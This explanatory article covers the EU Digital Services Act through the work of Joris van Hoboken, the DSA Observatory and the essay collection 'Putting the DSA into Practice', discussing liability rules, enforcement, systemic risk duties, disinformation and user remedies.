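# Joris van Hoboken, the DSA Observatory and "Putting the DSA into Practice"

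## Joris van Hoboken, the DSA Observatory and the law they study

The Digital Services Act (Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, "the Act") is the European Union's main law on online services that carry other people's content, including web hosts, marketplaces, search engines and social media. Joris van Hoboken is professor of information law at the University of Amsterdam and founding director of the DSA Observatory, a research project that has followed the Act since it was a draft. In 2023 he and five co-editors published *Putting the DSA into Practice*, fifteen short essays by academics, policymakers and campaigners on whether the Act would work.

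Van Hoboken received graduate degrees in theoretical mathematics in 2002 and law in 2006, according to *Prof. J.V.J. van Hoboken*, his profile at Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR). He completed a doctorate in 2012 with a thesis on search engines and freedom of expression. Search engines don't write the pages they list, but their rankings largely determine which ones people find. He had already published an article in 2009 on the need to update EU liability rules for such services. He now holds a chair at IViR covering law and digital infrastructure. He was a co-director of the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom in 2006 and sat on its board until 2017, for a time as chair. Until September 2022, he also held a part-time chair in Brussels that Microsoft supported.

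### How the Act works

The Act combines a new set of duties with an older liability exemption, which the EU introduced in the e-Commerce Directive of 2000. Under the exemption, a host is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, and it stays protected if it removes the content promptly once it does know. Without this protection, a company that stores millions of users' posts, and cannot read them all, might have to answer in court for every libel or pirated film among them.

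The new duties, called due diligence obligations, concern how a service runs its systems and procedures, and they apply whether or not the service is liable for any particular post. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that they come in layers. Some bind every "intermediary service", a term that includes companies that merely transmit data. Hosts, which store information at a user's request, have further duties, such as running a channel through which people can report illegal content. Online platforms, which are hosts that also spread users' content to the public, must also handle complaints about their moderation decisions. Very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have the heaviest duties. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning broad harms such as effects on elections or fundamental rights, and must give approved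 researchers access to data. The European Commission (2025) calls the arrangement "a novel asymmetric system". The Commission is the main supervisor of these very large services, while national regulators oversee most others.

The Commission proposed the Act in December 2020. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted it on 19 October 2022, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal eight days later. The first very large platforms had to comply from August 2023 and everyone else from 17 February 2024, according to Democracy Reporting International's *The DSA now applies in full* (2024).

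### What changed in the liability rules

Most public argument about the Act concerns its new duties. In his essay in the book, Folkert Wilman, a Commission official writing in a personal capacity, examined the older rules and found that legislators had mostly preserved them. Articles 4, 5 and 6 of the Act repeat almost word for word Articles 12, 13 and 14 of the Directive, which covered transmission, temporary copying ("caching") and hosting respectively.

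Legislators also wrote into the DSA some points that few lawyers had disputed. A host that loses the exemption is liable only if a court finds a basis for liability in another EU or national law. The Court of Justice of the EU had already held this in 2010, in a case about Google's advertising service. The exemption covers civil, criminal and administrative liability, whichever law makes the content illegal. Article 6(3) is largely new and deals separately with the liability under consumer law of marketplaces where consumers buy from traders.

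Deciding which hosts qualify for the exemption is harder. Under the Court's case law, a provider must be "neutral" towards its users' content, meaning that it must not play an active role that gives it knowledge of or control over that content. In L'Oréal v eBay, the Court held that a marketplace can remain neutral while storing sellers' offers, setting the terms of service, taking payment and giving buyers general information. It loses that neutrality if it optimises the presentation of the offers or promotes them.

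Wilman reports two criticisms of this test. Some critics think the Court misread the Directive by applying to hosts a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the preamble) about activity "of a mere technical, automatic and passive nature". Others think many hosts are not neutral anyway, given how they make money. Legislators still put the test in recital 18 of the Act, but left out the word "passive". Wilman concludes that it is a mistake to sort hosts into active and passive ones, because a host may be active to some extent as long as its activity does not give it knowledge or control. He admits that neutrality is not a very clear standard, but argues that an entirely new one would have cast doubt on the existing case law. What counts as knowledge or control matters a great deal for social media companies, whose business is ordering and promoting posts.

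Wilman also expects the meaning of the test to change, even though its wording is almost the same. Under the Directive, counting as an intermediary only benefited a company. Under the Act, that status also brings the due diligence obligations, and he finds it hard to imagine that a platform could escape them by making itself "too active". EU courts routinely interpret legal terms in light of a law's purpose, so the Act's new purpose may lead them to read the test differently.

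Wilman also singles out the change made by Article 7, often called the "Good Samaritan" clause. Hosts had worried that if they searched for illegal content on their own initiative, a court might find them too involved to qualify for the exemption. Under Article 7, such searches do not by themselves disqualify a host that acts diligently and in good faith. The Court had already said something similar about YouTube's copyright filters, but the requirements of diligence and good faith are new. Wilman defends them by arguing that a careless filter can remove a lot of lawful material.

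Searching for illegal content can put a host at risk, because once it knows of such content it must remove it or lose its protection. Wilman thinks this will deter few hosts from searching, since they can remove what they find and are at risk only where the illegality is plain without detailed legal analysis. This is less reassuring for users, because a wrongful removal usually does the host little harm, so a host in doubt has a strong reason to delete. Van Hoboken raised the problem of over-removal while the Act was still a draft.

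### Van Hoboken's route to the Act

He began working on hosting for the Commission before the DSA was drafted. In 2018 he, João Pedro Quintais, Joost Poort and Nico van Eijk completed *Hosting intermediary services and illegal content online*, a short study of which services could rely on the hosting exemption in Article 14 of the Directive. They drew up a new typology of hosts for policymakers and reviewed the Court's case law. They also described how different hosts earn money and how this may affect their willingness to act against unlawful material. The exemption takes no account of revenue, so a firm that rents out server space faces the same test as one that sells advertising around users' videos, though they may have quite different reasons not to act.

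In August 2021, van Hoboken and his Observatory colleague Ilaria Buri asked in *The DSA Proposal's Impact on Digital Dominance* (Buri and van Hoboken, 2021) whether the draft would strengthen the companies it was meant to restrain. They started with the Commission's forecast that a single set of EU rules would save a medium-sized firm about €400,000 a year if it operated in three member states and about €4 million if it operated in ten. They agreed that common rules help small firms, and they did not find that the cost of compliance would be prohibitive. But they advised taking the figures "with a grain of salt" because the Commission had left out the cost of out-of-court disputes, and it was unclear whether it had counted the cost of moderating undesirable but legal content.

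Their main economic point was that scale favours large companies. A social network that operates across borders needs moderators who know each country's language, politics and culture, and a large company spreads that expense over far more users. It also has more posts and user reports to use in automating moderation, and it already has staff who manage risk. Common rules therefore help small firms but don't help them catch up. They inferred this from the structure of the business and offered no measurements of their own, but nothing in the Commission's figures contradicts it.

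They then turned to power over speech. The draft left the first decision about what is illegal largely to the platforms, and the threat of fines gave them a reason to remove lawful posts too. Users' complaints would go to the platform itself, which remained free to set its own terms of service. The risk assessments also worried them. A dominant platform would have to weigh free expression against the fight against disinformation and other harms, and only the Commission and a board of national regulators could influence the result. Once those bodies had issued guidance, a platform could cite it to defend its own moderation standards. Buri and van Hoboken feared that the assessments would lead to an understanding between regulators and big companies at users' expense.

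Buri and van Hoboken opposed suggestions that large, actively moderating services should lose the liability exemption, because they thought this would probably harm fundamental rights. If lawmakers wanted to make the exemption conditional on due diligence, they wrote, the condition should apply only to dominant services. They preferred to put stricter limits on how those services moderate speech on matters of public concern, and to require very large platforms to follow human rights standards. Article 14 of the final text goes part of the way. It requires intermediaries to have due regard to users' fundamental rights when they enforce their terms, but it sets no stricter standard of moderation for dominant services.

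Buri and van Hoboken also complained that the draft was unclear about search engines, messaging and internet infrastructure, which would leave the big social networks and marketplaces with the most legal certainty. Scholars still disagree about how to classify search engines, the subject of van Hoboken's thesis nearly a decade and a half ago. The Act calls them intermediary services without stating which kind. *Between Search and Platform* (2026), a paper on how the Act applies to ChatGPT, argues that they are hosts, partly because legislators rejected a proposal to give them their own category. The Council at one stage wanted them to have the exemption for caching instead.

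The second paper of 2021 was longer and more descriptive. In *The Digital Services Act (DSA) proposal*, a 43-page discussion paper dated 28 October, Buri and van Hoboken first set out the existing EU law and then went through the draft's general provisions, liability rules and due diligence obligations. They reported what interested groups and parliamentary committees wanted to change, and noted where the text needed clarification or more debate. They emphasised fundamental rights. They left the chapter on enforcement for later, and enforcement became the first theme of the book.

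The article numbers in the 2021 papers can confuse readers today. The Observatory has since added a warning to its notice of the longer paper, Buri and van Hoboken's *The DSA proposal*, that the final Act renumbered many provisions. "Article 14" is the most confusing number because it covers the hosting exemption in the Directive, the reporting of illegal content in the draft, and terms of service in the Act.

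| Subject | Draft of 2020 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Liability exemptions | Articles 3–5 | Articles 4–6 |
| Terms of service | Article 12 | Article 14 |
| Reporting illegal content | Article 14 | Article 16 |
| Complaints to the platform | Article 17 | Article 20 |
| Systemic risk | Articles 26–27 | Articles 34–35 |

### The Observatory

Both papers came out of the DSA Observatory, which IViR started in January 2021, a month after the Commission published its draft of the DSA. The Observatory says on its website that it aims to provide independent scientific input into the debate, particularly on how to confront the power of platforms from the standpoint of fundamental rights and democratic values. The core team listed there includes van Hoboken, Buri, Quintais, Paddy Leerssen, Natali Helberger, Martin Senftleben and Ronan Fahy, who also publishes under the Irish form of his name, Ronan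 Ó Fathaigh. John Albert and Magdalena Jóźwiak have since joined.

The Open Society Foundations, George Soros's philanthropic network, paid for the Observatory's launch. Civitates, a European fund for democracy and solidarity, has also supported the project, as has the Dutch education ministry through a legal research programme. More recently, the German foundation Stiftung Mercator has funded a network in which the Observatory works with two German research institutes.

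Since the Act took effect, the Observatory has moved from advising on the draft to following how the law is used. Its recent analyses cover the first reports from out-of-court dispute bodies, online violence against women, and a Dutch lawsuit over Meta's recommender systems. The claimant in that suit is Bits of Freedom, van Hoboken's former organisation, but Matteo Fabbri wrote the analysis. Van Hoboken also helped organise week-long summer courses on European platform regulation in 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to the University of Amsterdam.

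The two conferences give some idea of how the field has grown. The first took place on 15 and 16 February 2024, ending the day before the Act became fully applicable. It had 70 speakers and 250 participants, according to *Conference's notes* from Cnam, a Paris institution whose staff attended. Jahangir (2026), in *The Digital Services Act is a Lightning Rod for Debate*, recalled nearly 40 papers there. The second, on 16 and 17 February 2026, had 100 papers, according to the DSA Observatory. Albert told Jahangir that most submissions dealt with the Act's approach to risk. Leerssen said that scholars in 2024 had little more than the Act's text to discuss, but now had Commission decisions, company reports and court cases.

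Leerssen also said that US politicians' attacks on the Act as censorship had made people in the field reluctant to criticise it at all, for fear of legitimising those attacks. If he is right, what scholars wrote about the Act in 2021 and 2022 may be franker than some of what they have written since.

### How the book came about

*Putting the DSA into Practice* began as an online symposium that the Observatory ran with Verfassungsblog, a website for debate on constitutional law. The opening post, *The DSA has been published* (2022), subtitled "now the difficult bit begins", went up on 31 October, four days after the Act appeared in the Official Journal and in the same week that Elon Musk bought Twitter. Van Hoboken wrote it with Buri, Quintais, Fahy, Naomi Appelman and Marlene Straub. The same six edited the collected essays, which Verfassungsblog published under its own imprint in early 2023.

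The foreword is a revised version of that post. In it, van Hoboken and colleagues name three themes: how regulators will implement and enforce the Act, whether people affected by moderation decisions or online harm can get justice, and what effect the Act will have outside Europe. They expect "an uphill battle" on all three. They cite the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as a warning because they think weak enforcement has undermined its ambitious rules. They also question the choice of the Commission as chief supervisor, because it is the EU's executive and not an independent regulator. Much of the rest consists of open questions, including whether the public will accept national authorities that oversee the moderation of speech.

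This foreword is the only part of the book that van Hoboken is credited with writing. Sixteen other people wrote the fifteen essays, and Buri is the only editor among them. They do not agree with one another. Sebastian Becker Castellaro and Jan Penfrat think the Act leaves the most harmful platform businesses largely untouched, while Alexandra Geese, a member of the European Parliament, thinks it could help stop the rise of authoritarian governments.

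## Who enforces the Act, and how far it reaches lawful speech

The Commission alone enforces the duties that apply only to very large platforms and search engines, such as risk assessments, audits and access to data for researchers. It shares enforcement of these companies' other duties with national regulators. Each member state appoints one regulator as its Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in a company's home country may act on a suspected breach of a shared duty if the Commission has not. That coordinator also supervises smaller services based there.

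The Commission can demand information, order urgent interim measures, make a company's promises legally binding and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Very large services pay for this supervision through an annual fee. In his essay in the book, the legal scholar Nicolo Zingales questions why the Act caps the fee at 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income for the previous year. Under that cap, a company with €10 billion in net income pays at most €5 million, and one that makes a loss pays nothing. Zingales wonders whether the Commission underestimated how much an uncooperative company could cost it.

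### The lesson of the GDPR

The GDPR gives the lead in cross-border cases to the authority in the country where a company has its main European base. For many of the largest US technology companies that country is Ireland, and critics accused its authority of weak enforcement. Buri reports in the book that in 2022 Margrethe Vestager, a vice-president of the Commission, admitted that member states had felt "distrust" of Ireland as a regulator of Big Tech.

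The Commission's draft of the Act nevertheless gave the main role to the coordinator in the company's home country. In *The Enforcement Aspects of the DSA*, Zeybek and van Hoboken (2022) compared this draft with the Council's version, which gave the Commission exclusive power over the special duties of very large services. They thought the Council might be trying to avoid repeating the GDPR's problems, and that a central regulator could apply the law more consistently. But they had doubts about the Commission's independence, as the book's foreword later did, and asked where it would find the expertise. The limits of lawful speech also differ between countries, so the Commission would still need help from national bodies.

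Zeybek and van Hoboken were also concerned about overlapping laws. A recommender system that uses personal data comes under both the Act and the GDPR, so two regulators could give a company conflicting instructions. The draft mostly let member states decide whether their regulators would consult one another. Stricter rules on cooperation would reduce the conflicts but could slow enforcement, and the two authors did not claim to know the right balance. Van Hoboken wrote separately about the move from the GDPR to platform regulation in *European Lessons in Self-Experimentation*, an essay for a Canadian think tank.

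### Independence

Buri's essay develops the objection about the Commission's independence. Article 50 of the Act requires national coordinators to act with "complete independence" and take no instructions from other public authorities or private parties, while the Commission is a political body that proposes laws and helps negotiate them. Buri accepts that there were good reasons to centralise enforcement, but she thinks the Commission's other policies will probably influence how it judges platforms.

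One of Buri's examples is the transfer of personal data to the United States, where the Commission has to weigh trade against privacy. It approved two successive arrangements, and the EU's Court of Justice struck down both, in 2015 and 2020, because they did not adequately protect Europeans' rights. Another is the Commission's 2022 proposal to make companies scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. The proposal's explanatory memorandum envisaged companies using their risk assessments under one law to help comply with the other. Buri fears that the Commission might therefore accept intrusive scanning as a way to reduce risks under the Act, although the Act rules out any general duty to monitor users.

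These examples show that the Commission has conflicting aims. It had not yet made any decisions under the Act, so it was still a guess whether those aims would distort them.

Geese is more hopeful about the Act but reaches a similar conclusion. She welcomes the supervisory fee because it lets the Commission hire experts, but in the long term she wants a separate, independent European authority. She worries that far-right governments could send commissioners to Brussels who would rather protect polarising algorithms than democracy. She named Italy, Sweden, Poland and Hungary as countries that might do so in 2024.

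The law requires national coordinators to be independent, but Julian Jaursch, a researcher at a Berlin think tank, argues that a legal guarantee is not enough. His essay recommends that a coordinator have its own budget, disclose its meetings with lobbyists and make staff wait before they move to or from a platform. It also recommends that the government not choose the coordinator's leaders alone. Jaursch wants the coordinator to employ data scientists, offer fellowships to outside experts and form temporary teams with other regulators, for example when a case involves both consumer and media law.

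Jaursch's reason is that these bodies do much more than coordinate. They receive users' complaints, approve researchers who want platform data and certify out-of-court dispute bodies. If an Italian user suspects an Irish-based service of manipulative design, the Italian coordinator makes a first assessment and sends the complaint to Ireland. If the Irish coordinator does nothing, three other coordinators can ask for an investigation through the European Board for Digital Services, where all the coordinators meet and the Commission chairs. Jaursch preferred a new, specialised regulator in each country but expected most governments to give the job to an existing one.

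### How the risk duties work

Article 34 requires very large services to assess their systemic risks every year, and also before they launch any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. It lists four groups:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harm related to gender-based violence, public health, children, or people's physical and mental well-being.

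A company must examine how its systems, including its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data, contribute to each of these risks. Article 35 requires it to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds. The Act lists eleven possible kinds of measure, such as changing how the service ranks posts, adapting its terms of service or labelling realistic fakes.

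Under Article 37, the company pays an independent auditor to check its compliance at least once a year. The company must publish the audit, the risk assessment and the measures taken within three months of receiving the audit. Article 40 gives the Commission access to the company's data. Researchers can also get access to study systemic risks, if the coordinator in the company's home country approves them. Geese finds this condition disappointing because a big company has the most influence in its home country.

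Zingales calls this arrangement "meta-regulation": a company writes its own rules, and the regulator supervises how it does so. The rules can then suit each service and change quickly, and the company bears much of the cost. But the company may follow the letter of the law while evading its purpose. Auditors and researchers are supposed to detect this, but Zingales sees problems with both. An auditor must not have sold the company other services in the previous 12 months and may not audit it for more than ten years in a row, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. Researchers may receive incomplete data because the Act also protects trade secrets and users' privacy. He thinks that only a public auditing system could remove the auditors' conflict of interest, and that such a system would itself need protection against capture by the industry.

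In his essay, Alessandro Mantelero objects that the Act requires companies to assess harm to fundamental rights without giving them a workable method. Companies have some experience assessing human rights, but much less measuring harm to "civic discourse". He would have preferred two categories, illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, because the second covers most of the Act's other categories. He also thinks the Act focuses too much on a platform's features and too little on the circumstances in which people use it. A new disinformation technique can make an old feature dangerous, but only a new feature triggers an extra assessment.

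Mantelero also points out that the Act sets no maximum level of risk for companies. A high-risk practice may continue as long as the company takes reasonable measures to reduce the risk. Article 37 does not clearly require auditors to redo the company's assessment of fundamental rights. He warns that the audit will be a formality if they only check that an assessment exists.

Asha Allen applies the same duties to online violence against women. She cites a European survey in which 51% of young women hesitated to join online debates after seeing or experiencing abuse. She mainly argues that people can face several kinds of discrimination at once. False stories about a black woman running for office, for example, may be sexist and racist, and may also affect an election. A company that assesses each risk separately could miss how they combine, so Allen wants it to compare the results before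 finishing the assessment. She also warns that moderation can remove too many posts by women of colour while leaving up the abuse they receive. Allen and Mantelero both object to treating the risks as separate items on a checklist, though Mantelero wants fewer categories and Allen wants more detail within them.

### How the Act reaches disinformation

The hardest cases for these duties involve speech that is false or harmful but legal. In *The Regulation of Disinformation Under the Digital Services Act*, Ó Fathaigh, Buijs and van Hoboken (2025) point out that the Act mentions disinformation only in its recitals, not in its articles, and does not define it. They nevertheless identify several ways in which the Act affects disinformation.

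The first is national criminal law. The Act defines "illegal content" as anything that breaks EU law or the law of any member state, provided that the national law complies with EU law. Malta makes it a crime to spread false news maliciously if it is likely to alarm the public, and Cyprus has a similar offence. Courts and administrative authorities, including the police, can use Article 9 of the Act to order platforms to act against such material. Anyone can also report it under Article 16. A valid report may count as knowledge of illegal content, so a platform that leaves the post up risks losing its liability exemption. Ó Fathaigh and colleagues note that Meta has reported receiving Article 9 orders based on national laws about misinformation. The Commission warned in 2020 that some of these laws were too broad and their penalties disproportionate.

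The Act covers lawful disinformation through platforms' duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. On a strict reading of Article 34, such disinformation is not a systemic risk in itself, but it can contribute to several, including harm to elections and public health. Before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, the Commission published guidelines on how to reduce such risks. Some of the recommended measures give users more information, such as labels from fact-checkers or games that teach people to recognise manipulation. Others reduce the reach of false posts or stop them from earning money. The guidelines were not formally binding, but the Commission said a platform that didn't follow them must prove its own measures worked equally well.

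Finally, the Act reaches lawful speech through the Code of Practice on Disinformation. The code began in 2018 as a voluntary agreement between the Commission and several platforms, was strengthened in 2022 and became an official code of conduct under the Act in July 2025. Signatories promise to enforce policies that limit the spread of false information. Following the code can count as a way of reducing risk under Article 35, and the Commission may hold a company's refusal to take part against it if the company doesn't properly explain why.

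Ó Fathaigh and colleagues examined what the signatories reported removing in the EU under this part of the code. TikTok removed more than 250,000 videos around the time of the 2024 elections, and YouTube removed almost 19,000 in the run-up. LinkedIn listed over 20,000 pieces of content in its March 2024 report. They conclude that most removal of disinformation happens under the code.

These figures should be treated with caution because they come from the companies and outsiders can hardly check them. An earlier study by Mündges and Park found that data in such reports was often missing or unreliable. The totals still show that platforms remove a lot of material under disinformation policies, although the Act doesn't require them to remove lawful disinformation. They don't show how many of the removed posts were lawful, or how many the platforms would have removed without the code.

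Ó Fathaigh and colleagues see some protection for users in Article 14, which requires due regard for fundamental rights. They suggest it might oblige a platform to label content rather than remove it where a label would be enough.

### Free-speech objections

Ó Fathaigh and colleagues worried more about the Commission's conduct than about the wording of the code. After the Hamas attacks on Israel in October 2023, Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the Act, published letters to X, Meta, TikTok and YouTube about illegal content and disinformation. He asked for answers within 24 hours and mentioned possible penalties. In August 2024 he wrote to X about riots in the UK and Elon Musk's live interview with Donald Trump. He warned that harmful content could spread to the EU and that the Commission might take interim measures.

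Twenty-eight civil society organisations criticised the first set of letters for treating disinformation as if it were illegal content. After the second, three groups accused the Commission of using the Act to pressure platforms at politically sensitive times. They asked what X was supposed to do about a future interview without monitoring everyone or restricting lawful speech.

The article compares these letters with cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In two judgments against Russia, the Court held that an official warning can interfere with free expression even without a penalty, and that the law must set clear limits on the officials who issue such warnings. Ó Fathaigh and colleagues think this raises doubts about whether Articles 34 and 35 limit the Commission enough. They conclude that the Commission needs firmer limits when it uses the risk duties against disinformation,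 but they do not say that the letters broke the law.

There is also a practical reason for restraint. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes an argument that disinformation campaigns depend largely on how people react to them, so politicians who draw attention to a campaign may make it more effective.

While the Act was still a draft, the legal scholar Alexander Peukert had gone further, arguing in Verfassungsblog's *Five Reasons to be Skeptical About the DSA* (2021) that legislators should delete the risk category about elections and civic discourse. He found the draft's phrase "intentional manipulation" of a service so vague that it could cover lawful posts that broke no platform's rules. The final text no longer requires manipulation for this category but still refers to civic discourse, so his objection applies at least as strongly to Article 34.

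Peukert's best example was Facebook's policy on claims that COVID-19 was man-made. In February 2021, after consulting health organisations, Facebook announced that it would remove such claims. In May it stopped removing them because investigations into the virus's origin were continuing. The Commission had been asking platforms to report what they were doing about COVID-19 disinformation. Peukert concluded that the Act should not require platforms, directly or indirectly, to remove lawful content. He also wanted to limit automated removal to plainly illegal content, as the Commission had recommended for copyright.

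His last objection was that the Commission, the coordinators and their Board would gather so much information about online communication that they could misuse it. This objection is less convincing, because he inferred it from the draft's reporting duties and much of that information is public.

The Commission argues that the Act regulates systems. Pingen (2026), in *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, summarises the first annual report on systemic risks, which the Board published with the Commission's cooperation in November 2025. According to this summary, the risks concern a platform's design and large-scale effects, not individual pieces of content. This fits the text of Article 34 but is harder to reconcile with a letter about a single interview.

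### Enforcement in practice

The Commission issued its first fine under the Act on 5 December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists three breaches. X sold its blue checkmark without properly verifying buyers' identities, which misled users and broke the ban on deceptive design in Article 25. Its public archive of advertisements lacked information that Article 39 requires, including who had paid for them. X also failed to give researchers the access to public data that Article 40 guarantees.

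None of these grounds required the Commission to decide whether a post was true or harmful, so the fine gives little support to the fear that the Commission would punish platforms for lawful speech. But its case against X, opened in December 2023, also covers the platform's measures against information manipulation, and the fine did not settle that part.

The timing is more relevant to Buri's argument. In *Brussels Fines Musk’s X €120M, Firing Shot in Transatlantic Tech Showdown*, Jahangir quoted an observer who noted that the Commission had just won legal backing in a case involving Amazon, and that the European Parliament was planning an inquiry into whether the Commission enforced the Act forcefully enough. An independent regulator might also wait for a helpful judgment, but it would have less reason to worry about Parliament. Van Hoboken discussed the politics of the fine with Hendrix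 (2025) in *Unpacking the Politics of the EU's €120M Fine of Musk’s X*, a podcast recorded after Musk had called for the abolition of the EU in response.

On the day of the fine, the Commission also accepted binding commitments from TikTok to show advertisements in its archive exactly as users saw them and to update the archive within 24 hours. The fine and the commitments both concerned transparency, where a breach is easier to prove than a failure to reduce a risk to society.

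In 2026 the Commission focused more on the risk duties. In January it opened an investigation into Grok, the AI tool built into X, over manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material. According to Pingen, one question is whether X assessed the risks before it introduced the tool, as Article 34 requires for features with a critical effect. In February the Commission opened proceedings against the online retailer Shein over illegal products and reward schemes that may be addictive. It had also preliminarily found that another marketplace, Temu, did too little to keep illegal products off its site (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review by Sarah K (2026) for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, highlights children's safety and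 addictive design as themes of that period.

The European Commission (2026) listed a preliminary finding against TikTok among its main digital news for November. The Commission also accepted Meta's commitments to make it easier for Facebook and Instagram users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026).

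On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had also failed to protect users from scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that millions of these advertisements had generated billions of views in the EU. The Commission's preliminary view was that Meta had not properly studied the scammers' tactics, such as AI-generated videos of public figures appearing to recommend an investment, and had done too little to detect fake accounts that posted them in bulk.

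This case bears directly on Mantelero's and Zingales's doubts about self-assessment. Meta had identified the risk, yet the risk remained largely unchanged through the company's first four annual reports. The Commission examined the quality of the assessment, which Mantelero feared auditors might not do. But the examination took a long time. The Commission opened proceedings in April 2024, and Meta can still reply to the findings before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine.

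## What users can do: complaints, dispute bodies and courts

The Act gives users remedies for individual cases, which start at the platform and can end in a national court. Users need them because a Commission fine may change how a platform behaves but won't restore a deleted post. People who want a post taken down can use most of the same remedies.

### When a platform removes a post

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) mentions a post about self-examination for cancer that a platform wrongly removed under its nudity rules. When a platform removes a post, Article 17 requires it to send the user who posted it a statement of reasons. The statement must include what the platform did, which law or which of its own rules it relied on, and how the user can challenge the decision. The same duty applies when a platform suspends an account, stops a post from earning money or shows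 it to fewer people. Platforms may therefore no longer hide posts without telling the users who posted them, a practice known as shadow banning.

The author then has at least six months to complain to the platform under Article 20, free of charge. The platform decides the complaint itself, but it may not leave the decision to software alone. If the complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its original decision.

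An author who is still unhappy, or who prefers to skip the internal complaint, can take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body under Article 21. The body has 90 days to decide, or 180 in complex disputes. The platform pays the body's fees, and the author pays nothing or a nominal sum. An author who loses does not have to repay the platform unless they clearly acted in bad faith. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but does not have to follow its ruling. The Commission's draft would have made these rulings binding.

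Users can get an order that binds the platform only from a court, and they may go to court at any stage. National law governs the procedure and the costs, and users often have to pay a lawyer long before they know the result.

### When someone wants a post removed

A person who finds illegal content can report it to the host under Article 16. The host decides whether to remove the content and bears the cost of handling the notice. A notice does not oblige the host to remove anything, but the host may lose its liability exemption if it ignores a clear and well-founded one. If it refuses to act, it must tell the person and explain how to challenge the refusal, though it need not give the full statement of reasons that an author would receive. The person can then use the internal complaint system, a dispute body or a court. The Commission's first draft offered no internal appeal against a refusal.

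Under Article 22, platforms must give priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national coordinator has recognised for their expertise and accuracy. The platform still decides what to do about each notice. The Act provides no funding for the flaggers' work, and there are few of them. Germany's coordinator certified three flaggers and one dispute body in 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the German network regulator.

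HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025) gives some idea of how notices work in practice. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, found that platforms removed only 44% of 301 items of illegal content in 2024. The sample was not representative and HateAid campaigns on the subject, so we can't infer from this figure how often platforms ignore valid notices in general. HateAid also had trouble finding a suitable dispute body. It took only two cases to Appeals Centre Europe, because that body checks whether a post broke the platform's rules but not whether it was illegal.

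### Speed against safeguards

Van Hoboken had studied this problem before the Act existed. The Dutch justice ministry's research centre, the WODC, asked his institute whether the Netherlands could create a procedure for quickly removing unlawful content that harms people personally, such as threats or revenge porn. For *Voorziening voor verzoeken tot snelle verwijdering van onrechtmatige online content* (2020), Van Hoboken, Appelman and colleagues surveyed the Dutch population, interviewed experts and compared the available legal routes. In the survey, 15% of respondents reported direct or indirect experience of such content.

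They listed seven obstacles that a victim may face. Some depend on the case, such as the type of content, the type of service, and whether the content comes back after removal. Others are the difficulty of identifying or reaching the service, the specialist knowledge required, the victim's personal circumstances, and access to a court.

An ordinary civil case took six to nine months. Urgent proceedings were faster but still required a lawyer. A petition based on data protection law did not require one, and judges handled it more informally. Dutch law allowed a judge to issue an order without first hearing the other side only in intellectual property cases. Reporting the content to the service was the easiest route, but the company made the decision.

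Van Hoboken and colleagues scored these routes on speed, cost, complexity, capacity to handle many cases, effectiveness, and safeguards for fair procedure and free expression. They found that no single procedure could be fast, cheap and able to handle many cases and also offer the best legal safeguards. They recommended stricter legal rules for platforms' own notice procedures, trials of simpler court procedures and a wider role for the data protection authority. They also recommended better information for victims, preferably from one central, independent contact point. They advised against giving a police report more weight in civil or administrative law, but thought clearer guidance on investigation and prosecution could help.

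*Access to Digital Justice* (Appelman, van Duin and colleagues, 2022), a book chapter that van Hoboken co-wrote, placed these findings in the European debate. It proposed treating unlawful content as a set of related problems that each need their own solution. The Act takes a similar approach: the platform makes a quick decision first, and slower, more careful review comes later. But this only works if people take their cases further and platforms accept the results.

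### Procedure before substance

In his essay in the book, the legal scholar Pietro Ortolani describes content moderation as a kind of private judging. A platform weighs one person's rights against another's and can enforce its decision at once, usually without a court ever reviewing it. The Act regulates the procedure and leaves most questions about permitted speech to other laws, an approach he calls "procedure before substance". He compares it to international investment law, where states set up ways to settle disputes before they agreed on what protection investors should have.

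Ortolani thinks Article 20 is too vague, because it could be satisfied by a few trained moderators or by something like the Oversight Board, the court-like body that Meta set up to review its decisions. Drawing on the experience of international arbitration, he argues that people need a predictable procedure that is similar across providers. He also regrets that the rulings of dispute bodies are not binding, because an earlier EU portal for consumer disputes showed that such schemes achieve little when traders have no reason to take part. Still, he thought platforms could not systematically ignore the rulings, because they must publish how often they implement them, and very large platforms can count compliance as a way of reducing systemic risk.

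Aleksandra Kuczerawy, another legal scholar, welcomes the three remedies because the e-Commerce Directive had none for people whose posts a host had wrongly removed. But she warns that they may be less complete in practice than on paper. A platform could take part in a dispute and then ignore the ruling, and few users would then go to court. She also wonders whether dispute bodies will favour users, since users choose the body and platforms pay for it. Platforms that had to restore too many unpleasant but lawful posts might write stricter rules. She would have preferred to try the system on very large platforms first, because they can afford it.

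Critics had already objected to handing such disputes to private bodies, which Daniel Holznagel called "private de facto courts" in 2021. Martin Husovec, also a legal scholar, replies in the book that a dispute body only gives a second expert opinion, telling a user how someone with no stake in the result reads the platform's rules. It does not write those rules or prevent the platform from changing them. In his view, this limits a platform's power without taking away its right to decide what lawful content to host. He also expects the accumulated fees to give platforms a financial reason to make fewer mistakes.

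His reply is a good answer to the charge that these bodies usurp the role of courts, especially now that their rulings are not binding. It is less convincing on why platforms would follow those rulings.

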